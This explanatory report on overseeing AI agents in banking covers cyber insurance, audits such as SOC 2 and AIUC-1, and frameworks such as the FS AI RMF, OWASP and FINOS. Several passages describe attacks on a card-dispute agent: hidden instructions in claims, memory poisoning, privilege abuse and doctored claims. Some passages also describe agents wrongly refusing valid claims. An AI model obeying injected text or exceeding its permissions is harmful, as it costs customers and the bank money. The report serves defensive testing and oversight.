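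A daily cap on refunds, with an alert, could make the loss much smaller. The bank's agent normally refunds about $55,000 a day, so the extra $33,000 would push the total past an $80,000 cap and set off the alert on the first day. If the bank then switched off the agent, it would lose about $25,000 rather than $333,000 over ten days. Across 1,000 banks, the insurer would owe $25 million instead of $333 million. An insurer therefore has good reason to require such a cap and to test whether anyone responds to the alert.

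### Did cyber insurance make firms safer?

Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, and researchers have studied whether those policies improved security. The results are mostly disappointing, though less so in recent years.

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined the coverage terms, questionnaires and pricing formulas in more than 100 policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. Insurers asked applicants about their security, but the most important factor in the price was generally the firm's size, measured by assets or revenue. A firm therefore could not expect to save much by improving its security.

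Some of the security practices that insurers ask about may reduce cyber incidents. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Firms that used automated tools to close off unnecessary settings and access were nearly six times less likely to have had a cyber incident than those that did not. These firms may also have been more careful in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show that insurance led any of them to adopt the tools.

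Insurance can also make matters worse. In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Tom Meurs and colleagues analysed 481 attacks, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. Insured victims were no more likely than uninsured victims to pay a ransom, but when they did pay, they paid about 2.8 times as much. The study adjusted for some other differences between victims but could not randomly assign insurance. If insurance caused the larger payments, it made attacks more profitable.

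The strongest evidence that insurers can change what firms do comes from the years after ransomware losses rose sharply, around 2020. In *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* (2023), Gareth Mott and colleagues drew on interviews and workshops with people in insurance, security and law enforcement. Participants described insurers raising prices and demanding specific controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The researchers did not measure whether attacks fell, but these accounts suggest that insurers can get many firms to adopt a well-known control by making it a condition of cover.

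None of these studies followed similar firms with and without insurance to compare their incidents, so the effect of cyber insurance on safety is still uncertain. The evidence for conditions of coverage is better than that for premium discounts.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Supporters of insurance as private regulation argue that insurers can set rules faster than legislators and have a financial reason to get them right. An insurer also sees losses at many firms, so it might learn from one bank's faulty update and warn its other clients. CSIS argues that insurers' requirements shaped corporate cybersecurity while Congress passed only narrow laws.

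Insurers have few losses from AI agents to learn from so far. In October, Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, had referred to "very limited claim activity to date". Li, an actuary, adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not behave the same way every time. Zhu replies that cyber insurers also started without much claims history and relied on scenarios and estimates of exposure. An insurer could go further with the dispute agent by testing it on several thousand old cases. This would give a fair estimate of ordinary errors but little idea of how often a vendor will ship a bad update.

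More claims may not solve the problem if insurers can't find out what caused them. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing detailed reports because plaintiffs might obtain them, so insurers learned less. A bank whose AI agent had wrongly refused thousands of customers would have the same reason to keep its findings private. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to gather the data.

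Insurers also often rely on applicants' unverified answers, though they can punish a false one later. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing cover may make applicants more careful in their answers, but in this case the insurer discovered the missing control only after the attack. To prevent a loss, an insurer could ask the bank to submit a $501 refund in a test system and send the result.

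Competition makes demands like this harder to impose. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements stayed shallow. An insurer that insists on a daily refund cap may lose the bank to one that asks only about revenue. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects market pressure to discourage some insurers from adopting broad AI exclusions. Insurers found it easier to demand more after they had all lost money to ransomware, and they may not insist on controls for agents until they suffer similar losses.

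Insurers may find a compromise between excluding agents and insuring them without checks. Big "I" reports that Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can open to an audit. A bank could then regain its cover by showing what its agent does.

A large bank might not buy insurance, because it can absorb $120,000 a year in wrong refunds, and a policy that pays at most $25 million would make little difference to a bank with $4 billion in capital. The small vendor that sells the bank its dispute agent has more reason to buy it, because business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they're insured. If the bank demands that proof, an insurer could get the vendor to test its updates before release, which would protect every bank that uses the agent.

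## What do auditors check, and what does a certificate prove?

A bank that buys its card-dispute agent from a vendor can see the agent's decisions but little of how the vendor operates. It may not know who can change the agent's instructions, or whether anyone tests an update before release. The bank could send its own staff to find out, but a vendor with 200 customers can't easily host 200 inspections a year. So the vendor usually hires one outside auditor and shows all its customers the same report or certificate.

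### How an audit works

The auditor and the client first agree on the scope, which is the systems, offices and months the audit will cover. They also need criteria, or requirements to measure those systems against. One criterion might be that only authorised staff can change the software customers use.

The auditor then gathers evidence by questioning staff, reading records, watching people work or redoing some of the work. Questioning is the weakest method. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that an examiner in a hurry may take the client's word on matters that need a proper check. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, which can be clean, clean except for a named problem, or adverse.

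Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve each change to the agent, and its engineers made 600 changes last year. The auditor picks 25 of them and looks for the approvals. If the engineers skipped approval for 5% of the changes, the auditor still has about a 27% chance of finding approvals for all 25. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 4%.

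Auditors often test a control built into software only once, because a payment system that rejects one $501 refund will reject the next one too unless someone changes the program. That works for the refund cap, but a language model may refuse a claim one day and grant the same claim the next, so an auditor who treats the agent as ordinary software will test it far too little.

The auditor also has to decide whether to examine the vendor's process or the agent's behaviour. Examining the process means looking for a policy, a named owner, a risk assessment and a schedule of tests. A vendor could have all of these and still sell an agent that refuses too many valid claims. Examining behaviour means having someone submit claims to the agent and record what it does. This gives better evidence about the agent, but only about the version tested, whereas a good process can keep catching mistakes after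 the audit ends.

### Three kinds of outside audit

Vendors of AI agents can choose among several audits. The three below differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they test, and in each case the audited firm pays.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a firm manages its AI | A service provider's controls over its systems and customers' data | An agent's safeguards and its behaviour under attack |
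| Who examines it | A certification body, usually one that a national accreditor has approved | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC runs the technical tests, and an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence |
| How often | A full audit every three years, with smaller ones each year | Usually once a year | Controls once a year, technical tests at least every three months |
| Result | A certificate | A detailed report with an opinion | A certificate and a report |

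ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a firm uses to run its AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certificate applies to the management system and does not show that any individual is competent. The certificate also doesn't show that any particular agent works well.

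The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certification body first reads the firm's documents and reviews the design of its management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. Accreditors supervise the certification bodies. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported that the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four bodies for ISO 42001 by September. Other countries have their own accreditors, so this is not a worldwide total.

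If the dispute agent's vendor holds this certificate, it probably has someone in charge of the agent and a procedure for assessing its risks. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor can complete the audit without testing the agent on any disputed charges.

**SOC 2** reports come from certified public accountants, who follow standards set by their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The accountants examine whether a service provider's controls are suitably designed and, in a "Type 2" report, also test whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year. The AICPA does not regard the result as a certification, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results, so unlike a bare certificate, it might show the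 bank that two of the 25 software changes had no approval.

Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". Processing integrity concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate, so it is the subject closest to whether the agent decides claims correctly. A vendor whose report covers only security could get a clean opinion even if its agent refuses half the valid claims.

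The report also lists controls that the auditor assumes the customer will run. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which draws on 2024 data, reports an average of 8.9 per SOC 2 report. For example, the auditor might assume that the bank removes the access of employees who leave. If the bank doesn't, a former employee could still change the agent's settings, whatever the vendor's auditor concluded.

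The AICPA published a draft update of its criteria in October. The draft would add "points of focus" on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and model monitoring, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier. Under the current criteria, points of focus help auditors apply a requirement but are not requirements themselves. If that stays the same, a vendor could still get a clean report without addressing every point.

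**AIUC-1** is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. AIUC, which also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's product listing, counts 51 requirements. One mandatory requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, fits the dispute agent well. Outside experts must test the agent's use of its tools at least every three months, including whether it takes unauthorised actions or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. A tester could check, for example, whether a doctored claim gets the agent to change a customer's address.

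The vendor decides which agents to submit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the vendor close them, and the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and other tests, and an accredited auditor decides whether it meets the standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers these audits, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

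KPMG put its aIQ Capture platform through more than 900 technical tests for its certificate and reported no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. That is much more evidence about behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires, but it doesn't rule out minor flaws or give a failure rate for each kind of attack.

Other holders include the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. In November, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The certificate has therefore at least reached firms whose agents work with financial records.

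A pass may not cover how the bank uses its agent or every way the agent could fail. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser writes that the standard does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He advises buyers to find out which model versions the auditor examined. If the bank connects the agent to its debit-card system, the certificate may no longer apply to what the bank is running. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, lists tests for hallucinations, prompt injections, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Its list, which isn't exhaustive, does not include a test for wrongly refusing honest customers.

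### What can the bank's own auditors add?

Internal auditors can examine what a vendor's certificate doesn't cover, such as the bank's own settings and staff. They could check how long someone took to answer the alert on each day last year when refunds reached the daily cap. They could compare the list of people allowed to edit the refund policy with the people who edited it. They could also ask the night shift, without warning, to switch off a test copy of the agent.

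Auditors may look well beyond the card-services department. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes auditors tracing the output of generative AI through a bank's credit models into its reserves for expected loan losses. If the dispute agent's refunds count against merchants in a fraud model, an auditor would have reason to trace those refunds too.

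Internal auditors already know how to do much of this, because they have long traced transactions and checked who has access to what. Fewer are likely to know how to hide an instruction in a customer's complaint, or whether 300 test cases are enough. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, requires them to have or obtain the skills a job needs, so a bank can bring in specialists. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI systems. But the magazine belongs to the accountants' professional body, and accounting experience alone does not prepare someone to attack a language model. The article also notes that AI developers rarely grant access to their software, which would limit even a skilled auditor.

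Deciding what to audit against is harder, because without a rule on agents, an internal auditor usually has to use the bank's own policy. If the policy requires a quarterly review of refusals and card services does one, the auditor may find nothing wrong even though a daily review would catch far more mistakes. A good auditor can criticise the policy, but card services can reply that nobody requires anything stricter. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked for examples of the evidence and decision records that financial institutions should have. Such examples would give auditors something to use besides the bank's own policy, though AIUC would also benefit from more demand for audits.

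### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

In all three schemes, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer. The client usually wants a clean report quickly, because a customer has made it a condition of a contract.

Software has increased this pressure on SOC 2 audits. Dozens of companies now sell tools that connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves auditors from sorting through screenshots. Some of these companies also promise results within weeks or hours and refer clients to accounting firms that will sign the reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman competes with those firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing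 them. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants that their independence is at risk if an arrangement with a tool provider limits their control over an audit's scope, timing or evidence.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower made much more serious accusations against one such company, Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported allegations that the start-up, valued at $300 million, had generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the claims and says the reports are similar because they use standard industry templates. Several clients, including Lovable, said they were moving to other platforms.

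Similar wording would not settle the matter, because two small software companies that use the same cloud provider may legitimately have similar controls. Identical test results would be harder to explain, because real companies rarely make the same mistakes. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. A bank that approved its vendor based on such a report would then have to explain why it checked nothing else.

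Accounting firms also review one another's work. In May, the AICPA told these peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 audit is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When they suspect a problem, they may select several audits, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the reviewers will probably conclude that the audits fell short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices on 1 June.

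AIUC has a further conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if agents it certified caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC bears itself. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist has also suggested that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, which would give vendors another reason to want a certificate.

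In October, AIUC and the AICPA, an accountants' association, launched a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks. Accountants could bring more established rules on independence, but those rules would not remove AIUC's interest in selling insurance.

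An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who picks and pays the auditor can matter a great deal. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

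A bank could copy parts of the Gujarat arrangement, although pollution is easier to remeasure than the quality of an agent's decisions, and the Gujarat auditors may have started from an unusually low standard. The bank could choose the auditor and have the vendor pay, or repeat ten of the auditor's tests itself. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers of AI models to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing their risks have their own money at stake.

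### A yearly audit of software that changes weekly

If the vendor updates its agent every week, a yearly test covers one of about 52 versions. Quarterly tests, like those for AIUC-1, cover four. Zeltser recommends asking a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The vendor may still have changed the agent a dozen times since that test.

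Auditors can partly make up for this by examining how the vendor releases updates. They could pick 15 of the year's 52 updates and check whether the vendor tested each one before release, what the tests found and whether the vendor ever delayed a release because of the results. If it never did, either its software is very good or it doesn't take its tests seriously. The bank would learn more from this than from another attack on one old version, but the vendor would still need to tell the bank when a new version was coming.

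### What happened when a city required audits?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, makes employers commission a bias audit of any automated tool they use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias.

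The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or weren't covered by it. Some may not have used such tools, and the law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool meets that test.

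The city's enforcement agency also had difficulty finding violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency found violations hardest to identify when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to a Comptroller's notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

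A legal mandate can set the criteria, require publication and penalise firms that skip the audit. With a voluntary audit, a vendor can choose an easier standard, keep a bad report to itself or not hire an auditor at all. But New York's experience suggests that a mandate does little if nobody can tell who has ignored it. A missing voluntary audit is easier to spot when the buyer requires one, because a bank that asks its vendor for a SOC 2 report will notice if it never arrives. Job applicants and the bank's customers don't have that bargaining power, so someone whose claim the dispute agent has wrongly refused can't demand to see the audit.

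### The auditors in the federal accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review their compliance.

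AI developers and a chipmaker made these promises, which do not bind banks or any other deployers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are also voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. If the auditors publish useful findings, a bank could consider them when choosing a model, but it would still have to arrange its own checks of the refund cap, the agent's permissions and the claims the agent refuses.

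## What have industry groups written, and who follows it?

Internal auditors who want to check a bank's practices against more than its own policy can use a list written by an industry group. The longest in US finance is the FS AI RMF, a framework of 230 control objectives from February 2026. Technical groups have published shorter lists that deal directly with agents. The lists are free, and banks don't have to follow them or tell anyone whether they do.

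### Who wrote the FS AI RMF?

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published the framework. KPMG helped write it and sells help with using it. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial entities took part, from credit unions to multinational banks and insurers. KPMG's web page about the same work, *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, includes advisers and companies that provide tools in the "more than 100", so the number of banks may have been much smaller.

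The US Treasury released the framework on 19 February, together with a glossary of AI terms. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says a council of financial firms and a committee of regulators developed both. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC belong to that committee, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. Two months later, the two agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their own guidance on models.

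The Treasury wanted banks to adopt AI sooner as well as more safely. Its chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said the documents would help institutions "move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". A bank that had held back its card-dispute agent because no standard existed could take the framework as a reason to launch the agent.

The framework builds on one that NIST published in 2023 for all industries. NIST sorted the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divided each into categories and subcategories. The Cyber Risk Institute added specific objectives below the subcategories. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, calls these objectives a "practical fourth tier".

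KPMG lists the 2011 model-risk guidance among the framework's references, but the agencies withdrew that guidance in April.

### From a questionnaire to a list of controls

A bank starts by filling in a questionnaire about its use of AI. The questions cover AI's effect on the business, governance, how the bank deploys AI, its use of other firms' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) explains how the answers place the bank in one of four stages. The bank reads the statements for the most advanced stage first and works down until it finds a stage where at least one statement fits. The stage determines how many objectives apply.

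| Stage | What AI does at the bank | Objectives that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Plays no part in critical functions or decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, without sensitive data or contact with customers | 126 |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | Makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, or works in critical functions | 230 |

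A bank whose only AI was the dispute agent would probably count as Embedded, since one matching statement is enough and the agent decides claims by itself and reads account records. All 230 objectives would then apply, even if the agent could refund only $5 at a time, because the stage describes the bank and not the agent. A bank that also ran the wire-transfer agent would need a separate ranking, perhaps by how much money each agent could lose in a day, to see that it should work on that agent first.

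The bank also has to judge its own stage. FTI gives the example of a mid-sized bank with a customer chatbot and a ChatGPT account for every employee. That bank could plausibly call itself Minimal or Evolving, a difference of 67 objectives. The right stage depends partly on whether any employee has put customer data into ChatGPT, which the bank may not know. It needs an inventory of its AI to choose properly, but building one is among the framework's tasks. FTI recommends choosing the higher stage when in doubt. As a consultancy, FTI may benefit from that advice, but a bank that guesses too low could skip controls it needs.

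Once the bank knows its stage, it uses a matrix that pairs each objective with a risk and advice on implementation. It compares the objectives with its current practices, lists the gaps and decides which to close first. A reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. KPMG warns that these examples will not necessarily satisfy a regulator or auditor, and says a bank should weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

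If the bank spent ten hours on each objective, it would need 2,300 hours. Rechecking 50 disputes a day, which would catch a faulty update within days, would take about 1,460 hours a year. A bank that didn't have enough staff time for both might choose the objectives, because a completed matrix is easier to show an examiner.

### What do the objectives require of an agent?

The largest group, 81 of the 230, concerns governance. Under the first, GV-1.1.1, the organisation "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into how it governs AI, and verifies that it keeps complying. For the dispute agent, these laws include the deadlines for resolving billing errors. The bank could add the deadlines to its AI policy and have someone confirm each year that the policy is current. Or it could move the deadline check from the language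 model to ordinary code and test that code with a late claim. A lenient assessor might accept either approach, but only the second would prevent mistakes.

Several other objectives bear more directly on agents:

- Human supervision. FTI lists GV-3.2.1 as covering policies on how people supervise AI. The bank's policy could say that an employee decides every claim above $500. To find out whether employees notice bad decisions, the bank would still have to plant some.
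- Monitoring. MS-2.4.1 concerns performance once a system is in use. A quarterly review and a daily sample are both monitoring, though the daily sample would catch a bad update far sooner.
- Shutdown. American Banker describes an objective on building ways to disengage a system quickly, and under control, when its performance becomes inconsistent. The bank has to decide what "quickly" means. The dispute agent pays out about $55,000 a day, so an hour's delay would probably cost little. A hijacked wire-transfer agent that worked around the clock could send about $83 million in an hour.

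A bank can decline to build the shutdown mechanism, although American Banker describes the framework as "mandating" it. Braswell (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, summarises ten objectives, including writing an acceptable-use policy and setting up a process for choosing vendors. He picked them for lawyers, so they probably involve more documents than the average objective.

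The objectives therefore give a bank a good list of subjects to consider, but they often leave open how good a control has to be. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because an $80,000 daily cap on refunds would be far too high for a credit union and far too low for the largest card issuers. The objectives could still have required each bank to set its own number and test it. For example, a bank could set a maximum time for switching off each agent and measure the actual time twice a year, so that an auditor could compare the two.

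### Lists that start with the attack

Engineers have written other lists by working out how an agent could go wrong. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common software weaknesses, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), part of the Linux Foundation, maintains a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures for financial firms. FINOS's *Introducing AIGF v2.0* describes six pairs of risks and countermeasures added for agents. Tetrate (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, announced the same expansion as its own work. The current version, FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), dates from 26 October.

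The two lists overlap a good deal. The matches below are approximate.

| What could happen to the dispute agent | OWASP's name | FINOS's name |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a claim makes it pay a fraudster | Agent goal hijack | Tool chain manipulation and injection |
| It uses a function that changes customers' addresses | Identity and privilege abuse | Agent action authorization bypass |
| A false note in its memory affects later claims | Memory and context poisoning | Agent state persistence poisoning |
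| An outside service feeds it false courier records | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | MCP server supply chain compromise |
| It trusts a message from a hijacked fraud agent | Insecure inter-agent communication | Multi-agent trust boundary violations |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data.

FINOS's descriptions are specific enough for an engineer to turn into tests. In one, a customer-service agent that should only look up balances finds a payment function that nobody blocked and starts making transfers. To test for this, the engineer could list every function the dispute agent's login can reach and try each one. Like JPMorgan, FINOS also warns that permitted actions can be harmful in combination, so the engineer would need to try sequences of functions too.

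FINOS's *Response to Consultation*, another submission to the Financial Stability Board, lists basic controls for agents: separate machine identities, lists of permitted tools, human approval at set points, protection for the agent's memory, and logs of tool use. FINOS also objects to relying on an agent's written reasoning as a record, because that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

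FINOS has a separate set of controls for systems of several agents, with requirements for assessing them. One control requires all traffic between users, models and tools to pass through gateways that inspect it. A tester can check this by trying to reach the payment system without going through a gateway. EFR, an association of large European banks and insurers, has published a similar library of agent risks, with examples from finance and sample controls.

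These lists have gaps that the FS AI RMF partly fills. OWASP's list concentrates on security, so it largely leaves out mistakes such as an agent misreading the rule on late deliveries, even if the agent wrongly refuses hundreds of honest customers. The FINOS list covers inaccurate output, bias, and model updates that developers make without telling their customers. But a technical catalogue helps less in deciding who owns the agent, who can delay its launch or what the board should hear about it. The FS AI RMF has many objectives on such matters.

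A bank could use OWASP's list to plan attacks on its own agent, FINOS's list to choose technical controls, and the FS AI RMF to find work that nobody has been assigned. It would not have to run every test three times, because a single test, such as submitting a doctored claim that tries to change a customer's address, would produce evidence for all three.

### Who follows the frameworks?

The most common figure in accounts of the FS AI RMF is the number of institutions that contributed to it, more than 100. That number doesn't measure adoption, because a bank could have commented on a draft without filling in the questionnaire. A bank could also have used all 230 objectives without telling anyone, since the framework is free and the assessment is private.

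Firms can also describe their use of a framework in terms that sound alike but mean different things. If the bank says its dispute agent is "aligned with" the FS AI RMF, it may have compared its policies with the objectives, or it may only agree with them in general. If it says the agent has been "assessed against" the framework, someone should have checked the evidence for each applicable objective and recorded any the bank failed. The bank should then be able to name the assessor, the date, the version of the framework and the agents covered.

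Even a real assessment can give a good score to a bank with a serious weakness. Suppose the bank meets 218 of the 230 objectives, or 95%. If the twelve it misses include the shutdown mechanism, the bank may be less safe than one that meets 180 objectives and can stop its agent in two minutes. A customer or vendor who receives only the percentage can't tell which objectives the bank missed.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists eight practices for governing agents, including traceable actions, limited access, ways to halt an agent, and a named person who is accountable. The bank writes that many such practices are "nascent" and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It also says it is building these controls to support more advanced agents in future. If the largest US bank is still building them, smaller banks that say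 they are aligned with a framework probably have work left to do too.

JPMorgan suggests looking at how often reviewers approve, change or override an agent's decisions, since the pattern can reveal rubber-stamping. For example, if the dispute agent had a known error rate of 1% and an employee reviewed 3,000 of its decisions in a month without changing any, the bank would have good reason to think the employee had missed about 30 mistakes.

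### What the deployers want

Firms that use AI have also organised to influence policy. From July 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, promoted expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a cross-industry group. In November, JPMorgan, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council, as reported by Mills (2026) in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*. They argue in an open letter that the government has consulted the companies that build AI but not those that use it.

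John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. If a developer discovered that hidden instructions could easily control its latest model, the government might know before the bank did, while the dispute agent was still reading claims. Bailey also worries that a developer might suddenly withdraw a model after an incident. The bank would then have 20,000 disputes a month and few employees who could decide them.

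Both requests would make agents safer to run, but they would also shift work to the developers. So would some of what JPMorgan asked of the Financial Stability Board. JPMorgan wants policymakers to expect minimum controls and adequate transparency from technology suppliers, but for banks it prefers "illustrative practices, rather than fixed technical requirements". It has a fair argument for the difference, because a bank can't inspect or repair a model it rents. But the bank's customers can't inspect its dispute agent either, so the same argument would support some minimum controls for banks.

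### Why would an industry regulate itself?

Firms in an industry share a reputation. If one bank's agent wrongly refused thousands of claims and it made the news, customers of other banks might stop trusting their agents too. Each bank therefore benefits when its competitors are careful. Banks also save money by writing the rules together. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) reports on a June meeting of about 50 technology executives and others. It concludes that banks gain no competitive advantage from developing their own AI compliance frameworks, because they use similar software and answer to the same regulators.

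Following the rules costs more than writing them, which gives each bank a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose 50 banks could each spend $2 million a year on better checks. Each bank's checks would save it $1 million in losses and save the other 49 a combined $4 million by protecting the industry's reputation. If all 50 paid, each would gain $5 million, or $3 million after costs. But a bank that secretly skipped the checks would still gain $4 million from the others' checks and spend nothing, leaving it $1 million better off than if it had paid. Only an expected penalty of more than $1 million a year would give it a financial reason to pay for the checks.

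If banks cannot punish members that ignore an association's standards, some will join for the reputation and do little to meet them. Economists call these banks free riders. Banks that planned to meet the standards may then lose interest. An association that wants every bank to join also has a reason to keep its standards weak enough for the least careful banks to accept.

Some sociologists are more optimistic and expect managers to improve even without penalties if they meet their peers, compare methods and see what respected firms do. The chemical industry tested both ideas on a large scale.

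### The chemical industry's experience

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and companies feared strict new laws. The industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on pollution, plant safety, transport and other subjects. For many years the association required no outside audit and did not publicly punish members who fell short.

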